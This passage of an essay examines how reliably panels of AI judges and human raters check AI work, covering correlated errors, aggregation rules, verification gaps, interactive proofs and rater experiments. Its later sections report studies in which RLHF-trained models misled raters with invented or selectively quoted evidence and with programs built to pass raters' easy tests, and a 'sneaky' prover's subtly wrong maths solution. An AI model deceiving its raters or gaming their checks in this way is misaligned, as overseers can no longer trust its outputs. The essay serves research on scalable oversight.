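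$$r = \frac{0.18 - 0.26\times 0.30}{\sqrt{0.26\times 0.74\times 0.30\times 0.70}} \approx 0.51,$$

so together they are worth about 1.3 votes.

The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be, because it is calculated from the correlation between pairs of votes, which doesn't determine how often a whole majority is wrong together. In the trap model, individual accuracy is 0.6 and *r* is 0.375, which limits the effective number to 2.7 votes. An opinion-leader panel can have the same individual accuracy, and it has the same correlation if raters follow the leader 61% of the time. Yet a large panel reaches 80% accuracy in the trap model and only 60% with the opinion leader. Kaniovski makes the point more generally by constructing one family of panels in which positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy and another in which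 it has no effect.

### An experiment with nine AI judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number of votes for a panel of nine AI judges. The judges were language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the strongest models available. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Each pair had labels from 100 human annotators, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

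The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each judge mistook one answer for another at each level of agreement among the human annotators. A simulated panel whose judges made these mistakes independently was right on about 94% of the items, 22 percentage points more than the real panel.

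The judges' votes look much like those in the trap model. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They voted unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimity was therefore far weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be, but it was still informative, because the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed.

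Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than other pairs, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, apparently because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more correlated. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding four more increased that by about a fifth of a vote.

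Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the same answer as the panel. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the shared errors, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better. This task is closer to what a rater does in RLHF, and the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes on it. The panel chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% if the judges' errors had been independent.

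It is harder to tell how much of the 22-point gap comes from shared training and how much from some items being difficult for everyone. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap to difficulty, or 13.5% with finer groups of items. But those groups are based on how much humans disagreed, so the estimates may miss sentences that are clear to people but hard for every language model.

Human annotators look better in Kohli's comparison, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. These figures are for simulated panels of ten, not real ones. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled annotations and treated the annotators as interchangeable. The results imply an average correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16.

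The human figures have a more serious problem because the correct answer is, by definition, whatever most of the annotators chose. If most of them share a misconception, it counts as correct, and anyone who avoids it counts as wrong. The method therefore can't detect the kind of shared error that matters most. Kohli's study is mainly evidence about AI judges, and it leaves open how many effective votes a panel of human experts has when judging work its members could not have produced.

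### What better counting can recover

If a simple majority wastes information, a better way of combining the votes might recover some of it. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a standard method that estimates each rater's error rates without an answer key. Applied to raters who approve or reject outputs, it works as follows:

1. Make a provisional guess about each output, for example by taking the share of raters who approved it as the probability that it is correct.
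2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater approves correct outputs and how often they approve wrong ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is correct, giving more weight to the votes of raters who seem better at telling the two apart.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that after one round, rater A seems to approve 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, while B and C each seem to approve 60% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. A approves a new output, and B and C reject it. If the output was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, A's approval multiplies the odds that it is correct by 9, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. The final odds are 4 to 1, so the method accepts an output that a simple majority would reject. The method also comes to give almost no weight to a rater who approves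 nearly everything. It resembles the log-odds weighting in the previous section, but uses separate error rates for correct and wrong outputs.

The Dawid–Skene method identifies careless raters well when mistakes are otherwise independent. But if most raters make the same mistake, it has the same weakness as weighting raters by their agreement with the majority, and repeating its steps can make the error worse. On Kohli's main dataset it scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Its best result was on a dataset of short stories with two possible explanations, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap to the accuracy predicted if raters' errors were independent.

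Kohli also tried weighting judges by their accuracy on known answers, which scored 72.2% on the main dataset. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four datasets. A third method chose weights from the correlations between the judges' errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on the story dataset, so Kohli considers it unstable. Weighting could help little here because all nine judges were about equally accurate and failed on many of the same items. If all nine choose the same wrong answer, any vote with positive weights will choose it too.

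Prelec and colleagues proposed a "surprisingly popular" vote, in which each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give it. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than the raters predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

Suppose ten raters judge a program with a subtle security hole. Seven miss the hole and approve the program, and they expect 90% of the panel to approve. The other three find it and reject the program, but they expect 80% of the panel to approve because they know the hole is easy to miss. On average, the raters predict 87% approval and 13% rejection. Rejection actually gets 30% of the votes, so it is the "surprisingly popular" answer and wins.

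The vote works here because the minority understands both the program and why others will misjudge it. It cannot help when every rater makes the same mistake, because nobody votes for the correct answer. It may also lead the panel to reject a good program, since three raters who wrongly believe they have found a clever flaw would vote and predict exactly as they would if the flaw were real. A developer could respond to a surprisingly popular objection by having someone inspect the alleged flaw, which would take little work and avoid trusting either side outright.

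Letting unsure raters abstain is simpler. Christiano and colleagues did this by discarding every "can't tell" response. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time and six others are guessing, the majority of all 11 is right 84% of the time. If the six guessers abstain, the majority of the remaining five is right 94% of the time.

Raters need some way of knowing when to abstain. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) models raters who first judge a series of practice items and learn after each one whether they were right. They use this record to estimate the probability that their accuracy is above one half, and they vote only if that probability passes a threshold. A rater who starts with no opinion about their ability and gets three of five practice items right would estimate a probability of about 65%. That rater would vote with a threshold of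 50% but abstain with one of 75%.

Karge proves that such a panel can approach certainty as it grows, but the proof assumes that raters' private judgements are independent. Abstention removes guesses, but a rater who has fallen for a trap is usually not guessing. In the trap model, every rater is right 60% of the time overall, so with enough practice they would all correctly conclude that they do better than chance. They would then vote on every item, including the traps, and the panel would still be right only 80% of the time.

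## When checking work is easier than producing it

If every rater on a panel misses the same flaw, counting their votes differently will not reveal it. How often raters miss a flaw depends on how hard the work is to check. Asking people to judge work they could not have produced makes sense only if they can recognise correct work more reliably than they can produce it, a difference known as the generator-verifier gap.

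Factoring a number can be much harder than checking its factors. To find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, someone working by hand could divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone given the answer "83 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication, and doesn't need to trust whoever supplied it, because a wrong pair would give the wrong product. For well-chosen numbers of many hundreds of digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, but it can multiply them back together in a fraction of a second.

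### What NP covers and what it leaves out

Computer scientists generalise this example with a class of problems called NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The certificate for "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is 83, and the certificate for "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is a completed grid. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is known as P ≠ NP.

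NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't show how much other work is easy to check, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect checking to be easier in general. The theory also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. A person multiplying 83 by 97 may forget to carry a digit, and a person reading a 40-page argument has many more chances to go wrong.

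Claims that no flaw exists are even harder to check. An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but there is usually no comparably short proof that it has none, because that claim covers every possible input. In such cases, producing work can be easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that is sure to stop, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

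Many outputs, such as a medical prognosis, come with no proof that raters can check. Even when raters can check work better than they can produce it, they may not check well enough to judge the work of a stronger producer. A chess novice, for example, may recognise good moves more often than they find them, but still be unable to tell a grandmaster's subtle mistake from a brilliant sacrifice.

### Leike, Wei and Wentworth on everyday work

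Jan Leike, a co-author of the backflip experiment, wants AI systems to do much of the research on AI safety while people concentrate on evaluating it. That plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation, which he argues is true in many domains in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time assessing work than their employees spend doing it, and if those assessments carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

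Leike's example closest to expert rating is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.39. The reviewers were evidently responding to something in the papers, though not necessarily their correctness. Leike claims only that checking is easier than producing for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

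He also gives exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is genuine. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike still describes alignment work as "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

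In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) compares how long work takes to produce and to check, and describes a difference that varies by task. Checking a Sudoku is far quicker than solving it, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test. Wei also says that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. This is true of what appears on the screen, but the layperson would not notice if the site stored passwords insecurely.

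Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is. Training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is and the check takes seconds, can be run on many solutions at once, closely tracks quality, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A panel reading research papers is slow and hard to scale. But Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and thorough tests save reviewers from tracing every line of a program. A developer may therefore gain more by paying experts to write tests than by paying them to vote on outputs.

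John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people can generally tell good work from bad. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect what people buy. Wentworth expects AI research to go wrong in the same way when the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

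The comments on his essay include examples closer to expert rating. A client could in principle have a computer verify a large piece of code from a contractor, but stating precisely what it should do may take as much work as writing the code. A reader of a single medical paper can look for made-up data or suspicious statistics, but the paper may not contain enough information to tell whether its result is right.

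One commenter replies that a buyer can benefit from a fridge without finding the best one. This seems right for ordinary purchases, and it suggests that part of the dispute is about how much harm a missed flaw would do. A reviewer who catches 80% of bugs is valuable if users can report the rest, but offers much less protection if a single missed flaw could be disastrous or if the producer is searching for flaws that reviewers overlook.

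The two sides also disagree about how much it helps that a careful reviewer can reject work they don't understand. If a program is too convoluted to follow, the reviewer can ask for a simpler one, so it needn't matter much that some programs can't be checked. But this only works when reviewers know they don't understand, so it doesn't protect against work that looks clear but is wrong. Both sides rely mostly on everyday examples rather than measurements of how well people judge work they couldn't produce, so neither has shown how large the gap between checking and producing is for a panel of raters.

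### Code, a proof, a business plan and a poem

Suppose a program contains a security hole that only one unusual input can reach. Writing a safe version may be easier than finding the hole, because programmers can stick to methods they understand, while reviewers have to understand whatever methods the author chose. Several reviewers could approve the program in good faith without finding the hole, so their approval is weak evidence that the program is safe. But if one of them finds the input, anyone can run the program and see it fail, which is nearly conclusive evidence that it is unsafe.

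A mathematician who would never have had a proof's central idea can still check its steps, since each should follow from earlier ones. Long proofs are harder to check because there are more steps to misjudge. A reader who judges each of 200 steps correctly with probability 99.5%, independently, gets through the whole proof without a mistake only 37% of the time. Informal proofs also leave out steps that the author considers obvious, and these gaps can hide errors. Still, a reader who objects to a step can point to it, and others can then examine it without rereading the rest.

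A panel can check a business plan's arithmetic and market figures and look for contradictions. These checks can expose flaws, but they can't show that the plan will succeed, because that depends on customers and competitors who haven't acted yet. The plan therefore resembles Wei's diet, but it is harder to judge because a company may also fail for reasons its planners could not have foreseen.

Poetry perhaps has the widest gap between making and judging, since most readers know which poems they love but could not write them. A developer who wants to know what readers enjoy can still ask people who can't write poetry, but their votes are then evidence of taste rather than of fact.

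### AI models judging their own work

Experiments can test AI models separately on producing answers and checking them, and an early set found the models surprisingly poor at checking. West, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *The Generative AI Paradox* on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summarising, common-sense reasoning and similar tasks. Crowd workers judged answers written by the models and by people. The models and the workers then tried to pick the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing the correct one.

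On a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed consistently high. GPT-4 also misread its own writing. After generating a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, it said the story mentioned only one design.

This comparison with people shows that the models were worse at recognising good answers than we would expect of a person who wrote as well, but not that recognition was harder for them than writing on every task. With images, West and colleagues found the usual gap, with models choosing the right picture more accurately than they produced one. The scores for writing also came from crowd workers, who often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for their length and elegance.

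GPT-4 is now several generations old, and in later measurements models mostly check work better than they produce it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three newer models judge the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem. This comparison is most informative where the models got most steps right. A model that approved every step would score the same on judging as on solving, so a higher judging score on those problems requires some ability to find errors. Where most steps are wrong, a model could also score higher by rejecting every step.

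A cleaner demonstration uses Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Deciding whether a network has one is a standard problem in NP. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes small language models that learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones accurately but could not produce a single correct route.

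These results fit Wei's view that the gap depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) measures the gap for factual knowledge and notes that West and colleagues studied a different class of task, which may work differently. Results from models are also weak evidence about people, who tire, skim and know different things from the systems they judge.

### Why one objection can outweigh four approvals

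If a flaw is easy to recognise once someone points it out, a panel shouldn't treat reports of flaws like ordinary votes. Suppose a piece of work has one fatal flaw, and each of five readers notices it with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A majority notices it only 32% of the time, less often than a single reader would, because each reader is more likely to miss the flaw than to notice it. But the probability that at least one reader notices it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

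Under the one-objection rule, a panel rejects work as soon as any reader reports a flaw. The panel can therefore catch a flaw that only one reader notices, but any reader can also reject sound work by mistake. If each of five readers raises a false alarm on 5% of sound work, the panel will reject 23% of it. If 80 of 100 pieces of work are sound, the panel will reject about 18 flawed pieces and 18 sound ones.

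Checking the objections removes most of this drawback. Suppose someone examines every objection, recognises a real flaw 95% of the time and wrongly upholds 10% of the false alarms. The table compares the rules under these assumptions. A flawed piece counts as caught only if someone identifies the real flaw.

| Rule | Flawed work caught | Sound work rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reader decides | 40% | 5% |
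| Majority of five | 32% | 0.1% |
| Any objection | 92% | 23% |
| Any objection that survives checking | 88% | 2.5% |

This last rule also suits the medical reply that most raters rejected even though it passed every criterion. The rule fits because each rater who objected named a different fault that a developer could check.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the mathematics for panels that accept work only if every checker accepts it. If the checkers are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by the probability of accepting correct work divided by the probability of accepting flawed work. In the example, checkers accept correct work 95% of the time and flawed work 60% of the time, so each acceptance multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and five multiply them by about 10. Work with a four-in-five chance of being correct, or odds of 4 to 1, then has odds of about 40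 to 1. Checking helps only if the ratio exceeds 1, which is possible even when each checker misses most flaws.

Shared errors weaken this rule too. Suppose each reader has a 0.7 probability of noticing an obvious fatal flaw and a 0.1 probability of noticing a well-hidden one, and the two kinds are equally common. The average is still 0.4, but the chance that at least one of five readers notices the flaw falls from 92% to 70%. Adding readers would improve detection of the hidden flaws only slowly.

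Tests with AI checkers support relying on objections instead of majority votes. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found majority voting "basically ineffective" for checking mathematical proofs, while rejecting a proof on any reported error worked better. It attributes this to AI checkers finding an error in only a small share of attempts but seldom reporting one in a correct proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies the same rule and notes that with extra runs the checker misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms, because each run can add objections but never remove any.

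The rule works badly for poems because one reader's dislike of a poem is not a finding that the other four can confirm. A developer who discarded every poem that anyone disliked would probably keep only bland ones. Counting opinions makes sense when the developer wants to know how many people hold them.

### Asking the producer questions

A rater who can question the producer may be able to check claims that they could not check from the finished work alone. For example, a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them, and a friend says the colours are different. To test this, the colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. Ten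 correct answers in a row are therefore good evidence of a difference that the colour-blind person still cannot see.

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A powerful prover, who may be lying, tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions that the prover can't predict. Theorists have shown that interaction can establish even some claims that have no known short written proof, such as the claim that a set of constraints has no solution. The method works because the verifier asks questions that a liar is likely to fail, unlike "Are you sure?", which a liar can answer fluently.

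In the standard theory the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt it to a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

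$$1-c(1-q).$$

The formula rests on the conservative assumption that a false claim passes a check whenever the person makes a mistake in it. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once it has passed enough checks. More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail because of human error or a poor answer from the model.

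For example, a person can check a claimed product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, without repeating the whole multiplication. The person picks a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by the second matrix, and multiplies the result by the first. The person then multiplies the same list by the claimed product and compares the two results. If the claimed product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so *q* is 1/2. If only one entry is wrong, for instance, they differ whenever the random list has a 1 in the matching place. With perfect checking, a wrong product passes five rounds at most 1 time in 32.

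Zhang and colleagues assume that people get each of these small checks right about 99% of the time. Someone using five checks would then accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. They assume that someone who does the full multiplication once gets it right about 94% of the time, and so would accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Under these assumptions, only the five small checks meet their targets of at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. When they assume that the full multiplication is less mentally taxing, it also meets both targets.

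These error rates are assumptions that vary between the paper's examples. In one, the person gets up to 1.5% of checks wrong at first, and this limit rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. In another, an organiser reviewing a conference schedule gets up to 10% of checks wrong. The mathematics also requires the limit to hold at every stage, not just on average, for any answer the AI might give, including an accurate one presented in a way that makes it hard to check.

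The schedule example shows how many checks this can take. A ten-session schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If only one requirement fails, each round has a 0.9% chance of exposing it. The organiser would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Going through all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. But if every botched check of a sound schedule produced a false alarm, that review would produce about ten, so the organiser would need to re-examine each apparent conflict before rejecting the schedule.

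Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people. They studied conversations in which one AI model questioned another, without the method's prescribed checks or acceptance threshold. On 198 difficult science questions, the verifier Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers unchanged, and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was useful evidence of correctness only on the first set. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the harder set, where Gemini accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

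## Experiments in which unaided raters judge answers with a known truth

The calculations so far have mostly assumed how often a person misjudges work, but experiments can measure it. Researchers choose tasks whose correct answers they already have, hide those answers from the raters, and ask the raters whether each output is right. The researchers can then count how many wrong outputs the raters approve.

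These experiments need an answer key, which someone must be able to work out, so the tasks can't be beyond everyone. Researchers therefore tend to choose tasks that people can judge well given enough time, and then give raters too little time. A rater with three minutes to judge a long text stands in for an expert judging work that nobody fully understands. The substitute is imperfect because a hurried rater knows what a proper check would involve, while someone judging work beyond their ability may not.

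### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. They used two kinds of task:

- Reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Such a passage takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit.
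- Programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

For the reading questions, the researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who did badly, especially anyone who agreed blindly with the model. Each rater had the passage on screen and three minutes per question. For the programs, the researchers kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well. These raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. In both tasks, raters earned more money for correct judgements, and no rater knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

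The researchers drew 250 questions from each dataset. They trained the reading model once with a reward model fitted to human judgements of answers to this kind of question, and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Arena, the public comparison site. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model. Because raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers instead rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests.

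| Task and reward | Total error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases in those rates don't come from a change in which questions it failed.

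An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss. The figure slightly overstates how often these raters were wrong, since the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, but at that error rate Condorcet's theorem predicts that a larger panel will do worse.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the training, so the averages don't come from a few gullible people.

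### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before training, raters could often dismiss the model's argument for a wrong answer without much reading. It might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. After training, the arguments consistently supported one option and included better-looking evidence, some of it invented and some quoted selectively from the passage. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with figures for what open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies, and the rater who approved it mentioned the statistics as a reason. Other arguments contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect. On the reading questions, raters also became more confident in their errors and more often approved a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

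Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the rater's own tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing. One would expect these changes from a reward for passing easy tests.

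As a control, the researchers trained models on the true answers instead. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less.

### What a panel of 11 would do

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose 11 independent raters each approve a wrong answer with probability 0.7, about the highest rate in the table. By Condorcet's formula, the chance that the majority approves it is 92%. At the 46.7% rate measured before training, that chance is about 41%. Training, which raised a single rater's false positive rate by half, would therefore more than double the panel's.

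A single rater approved 29.6% of wrong programs before training, when a panel of 11 would have approved about 7%. After training, the panel's false positive rate would rise to about 44%. The individual rate stayed below one half, so the panel would still do slightly better than one rater, but the gain would hardly justify paying 11 people.

Real raters would not err independently. On the programming task, raters' judgements correlated at 0.49 with the true result and at 0.63 with one another. If the true result were all that linked two raters, their judgements would correlate at only 0.49², or about 0.24. The raters evidently had something else in common, perhaps a habit of writing the same easy tests. Shared errors would change the 92% but would not make the panel reliable. If the same 70% of wrong answers fooled everybody, the majority would approve 70% of them, as often as one rater alone.

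### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training software cut every story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward an answer that sounded right but could not check it against the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the reading model came to give the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

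They then repaired the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full story, switching to a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

In a follow-up test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again. Accuracy barely rose above chance, which supports their view that the missing text was the main cause of the poor results. In the original experiment, however, accuracy fell as the reward rose, and this did not happen in the follow-up. The missing text therefore can't be the sole cause of that pattern, although they say at one point that it is. They had little computing time and did not test the other changes separately.

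The researchers also did not rerun the programming experiment, which had milder flaws. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to follow.

The original team replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They argued that a person with a few minutes can't check every answer against a long article either, that the judges in earlier research on debate had not seen the whole text, and that popular training software often cuts long inputs. They stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had other information, and that the original team never mentioned in their paper that they had withheld the story.

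The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary RLHF. Raters do often lack the time to check, but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the story from both the model and its reward model. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much standard training teaches models to mislead people. The critics don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

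The measurements of the raters still stand, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and the cuts affected the training, not the passages that the raters saw. Experienced readers given three minutes approved 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers, regardless of how the model came to write them. They also approved 41–47% of the wrong answers it gave before RLHF. Those figures are a concern for anyone deciding whether to trust such a panel, even if properly trained models turn out to write fewer answers of this kind.

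It is harder to say how far the figures apply elsewhere. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Wen and colleagues also point out that they did not compare more and less capable raters, and they kept the time limits fixed. More time may have helped, since the people who produced the reading task's answer key had no limit. But they were answering the questions themselves, with no model arguing for the wrong option, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra time.

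### Solutions that are easier to check

Raters' accuracy can also depend on how the producer writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the legibility (how easily a reader could follow and check the work) of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They asked 75 contractors to judge a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four contractors whose results were indistinguishable from guessing. Most of the others could presumably have solved the problems themselves, so the experiment helps isolate the effect of the writing on raters.

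The OpenAI researchers first trained a model only on whether its final answer was correct. It got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where a developer would most want a reliable check.

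To keep solutions readable, the researchers then had a large model, the prover, write for a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round of this prover-verifier game went as follows:

1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They told the prover to be either helpful or "sneaky". They rewarded it for solutions that convinced the verifier and that were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.
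3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again.

The verifier had to learn to catch increasingly subtle errors, while the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they found these solutions about as easy to judge as the model's solutions before this training, and the model was solving substantially more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier a thousandth the size of the prover worked well, but one ten times smaller than that, or one as large as the prover, led to solutions that were hard to follow.

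One of the sneaky solutions contains a single arithmetic mistake. In the problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75. Every other step follows correctly from the one before, so a reader who checks the reasoning without redoing the division will approve the solution.

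Contractors became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice would have hidden some of the decline and fatigue would have exaggerated it. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

Kirchner's first model and Wen's control models were both trained only on correctness, and their results are consistent. Wen's control models misled raters less often because their training didn't reward persuasion. But it didn't reward clear explanations either, and raters were often unsure about the reading questions. A developer can therefore make a model more accurate and still leave raters less able to tell when it is wrong.

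### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

Yes-or-no verdicts can overstate or understate a rater's skill. In most of these experiments, a rater who rejects a faulty proof because they object to a valid step is scored as correct. Kirchner's contractors had instructions to judge the whole solution, but the answer key recorded only whether the final number was right. A contractor who correctly rejected a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning would have been marked wrong.

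*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in which experts marked or described the errors. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, programming, contract law and Lojban, an invented language. Researchers can use the annotations to score whether a judge reaches the right verdict and whether the judge finds the same error as the expert. In one set of programming items, every argument reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason.

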